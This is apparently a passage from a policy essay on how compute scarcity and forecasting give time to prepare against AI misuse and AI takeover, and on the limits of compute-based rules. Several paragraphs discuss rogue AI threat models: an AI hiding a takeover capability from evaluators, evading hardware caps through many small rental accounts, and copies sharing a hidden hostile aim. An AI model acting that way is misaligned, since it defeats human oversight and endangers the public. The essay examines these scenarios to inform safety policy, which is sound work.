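The length of a buffer depends on how early people see the capability coming and how quickly it spreads. Good forecasts lengthen the buffer by starting it sooner. Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had begun by early 2025, because OpenAI's own tests showed its models were close to having that ability. Developers can delay the end of a buffer by keeping their best models private and releasing open versions months or years later.

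Unlike the protection period, a buffer concerns misuse by people. It ends when malicious people can get the AI, and they may need only a few copies. The protection period ends when enough copies can run to make a takeover credible, whoever owns the chips. If a model stays inside its developer for a year, the buffer lasts at least that long, but there is no protection period if the developer can run a million copies from the start. If thieves steal a model that is expensive to run in its first week, the buffer may end while a takeover is still years away.

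Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. People have often adapted to powerful new tools in the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Some of the same preparations would still help, since a rogue AI might exploit the same software flaws and use the same biological weapons as a terrorist.

### How long preparation takes

Finding flaws is the quickest part of securing software, as the jump in disclosures in mid-2026 showed. Installing the fixes takes longer. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later, but the worm still infected more than 200,000 computers. Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other critical systems, building the best models' skills into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a large attack.

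For biological threats, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing broad vaccines. A government could build a stockpile within a year or two. New medicines usually take longer because clinical trials take years, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. But they treat this bottleneck as something to improve, and ask how regulators could speed up testing.

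New institutions take even longer to set up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The agency began work in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bomb, and the treaty took effect in 1970. Enforcement was possible partly because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

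Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. Two of them argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

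A short delay is less useful when institutions are slow, because hospitals and ministries may not finish preparing before it ends. Slow institutions would also hinder a rogue AI that needed officials to make decisions or factories to deliver equipment, but they would do little to slow one that attacked through software.

One year is probably enough to study a new model closely and repair the most important software, and three years might be enough to strengthen existing agencies and build up medical supplies. Neither is likely to be enough to negotiate a treaty from the beginning. The delay is therefore worth most if people have already started slow work, such as treaty negotiations, when the delay begins.

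### How the time could be lost

The delay helps only if people recognise the danger near the beginning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that can be, even with good access. METR was trying to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain what it meant. The ability to plan a takeover would probably be harder to detect, since an AI with that ability might hide it.

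A lot can also change inside a company during a short delay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If scarce computing power gives one year of protection and outsiders need six months to notice a new capability, half of that year has passed by the time they notice.

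Standard tests may not give enough warning. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Most tests measure tasks with easily checked answers, but a takeover would depend on open-ended ones, so evaluators could warn too early or too late.

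Competition could also reduce the time available to study a dangerous model. A company with a capable but expensive model has strong commercial reasons to build a better one and to make the existing one cheaper, which shortens the protection period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, researchers would have to assess several new models before they finished studying the first dangerous one.

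In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies competing for customers and investors should police themselves. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for restraint. Amodei agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. He says companies need government support to coordinate, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

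OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed a way to protect the time gained by a delay. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits on its models' capabilities and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The length of the delay would then depend on how long the safety work took. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation with a similar purpose, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, but he considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

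Believing that scarcity gives protection could do harm by encouraging people to wait. In a 2025 post, Ryan Kidd wrote that the cost of o3 made him worry less about AI that wins by force of numbers, so the argument can change priorities. There is little direct evidence that it has made governments or developers less careful, but it could. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that scarcity will give two years of protection and a 50% chance that it will give none. The average is one year, so officials might plan a one-year programme to start when the danger appears. That programme would finish in time only if scarcity gave the full two years, whereas one started a year earlier would finish in time either way.

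### Could policy lengthen the delay?

Governments could require sellers of chips and computing time to report large customers. This might prevent a rogue AI running outside its developer's systems from getting more hardware as the world's stock grows. The AI would then be able to run more copies only through efficiency gains.

The table shows the estimated effect for the models from the earlier examples, which need 500 and 0.1 to 1 H100-equivalents per worker. The threshold is again 100,000 workers. Hardware without a limit again grows 2.6-fold a year, and efficiency grows threefold a year.

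| H100-equivalents at the start | Costly model, no limit | Costly model, hardware capped | Cheap model, no limit | Cheap model, hardware capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.1 years | 7.8 years | 0 to 1.1 years | 0 to 2.1 years |
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | None | None |

A perfect cap nearly doubles any delay that scarcity already gives, but it cannot create a delay where there is none. An AI might avoid the cap by renting through many small accounts, and 100 accounts with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would move the AI from the first row to the second. Reporting rules would not help against an AI that took over its developer's own chips. The longest estimate assumes that efficiency keeps improving threefold a year for almost eight years, which is very uncertain.

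As models became more efficient, a reporting threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 3,300 after one year and 370 after three to limit unreported clusters to the same number of copies. Regulators would be tracking many ordinary businesses. Toner thinks that chip export controls could limit who builds the largest computing clusters, but could never stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* also warns that once capable models run on local hardware, authorities cannot detect misuse by watching large data centres.

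Another approach is to slow the research that makes models better. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how they use their chips and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%. They think strong auditing could keep the error in these figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

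Someone must decide which work the limit covers. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI. This choice matters for scarcity because a company could describe research on cheaper inference as ordinary product development. If the limit covered such research and slowed efficiency gains from threefold to twofold a year, a hundredfold shortfall in copies would last 2.8 years instead of 2.2.

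But the chips taken away from research would be put to other uses. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, 51% of the company's compute serves customers. Such a slowdown could give people more time to study AI while leaving many copies of it running, which would be dangerous if those copies shared a hidden hostile aim.

### Efficiency gains weaken compute rules

Many proposed rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, it described a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that to train. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that this threshold alone could miss capable models. He said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident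 outside regulation.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold lower threshold covers that capability for only about 15 months longer. Rules based on the hardware needed to run copies would go out of date more slowly, because compute per copy falls about threefold a year.

Lower thresholds also affect more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. At $2 per H100-hour, with chips running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, that much computing costs about $14 million. Many start-ups can already raise this amount, and the price will keep falling, which supports his objection.

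Efficient training also threatens plans that depend on watching large clusters. Plan A, which backslashN discusses, would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller clusters outside the inspections could become dangerous sooner.

Pretraining loss could replace compute as the measure, but Kaplan warns, according to Radar Digital, that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment risks. Each copy might also need more compute to run, since models trained with more reinforcement learning often reason for longer.

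Anthropic instead proposes testing what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. These tests would remain useful as training became more efficient, but evaluators would have to recognise a dangerous capability, which is harder than counting operations.
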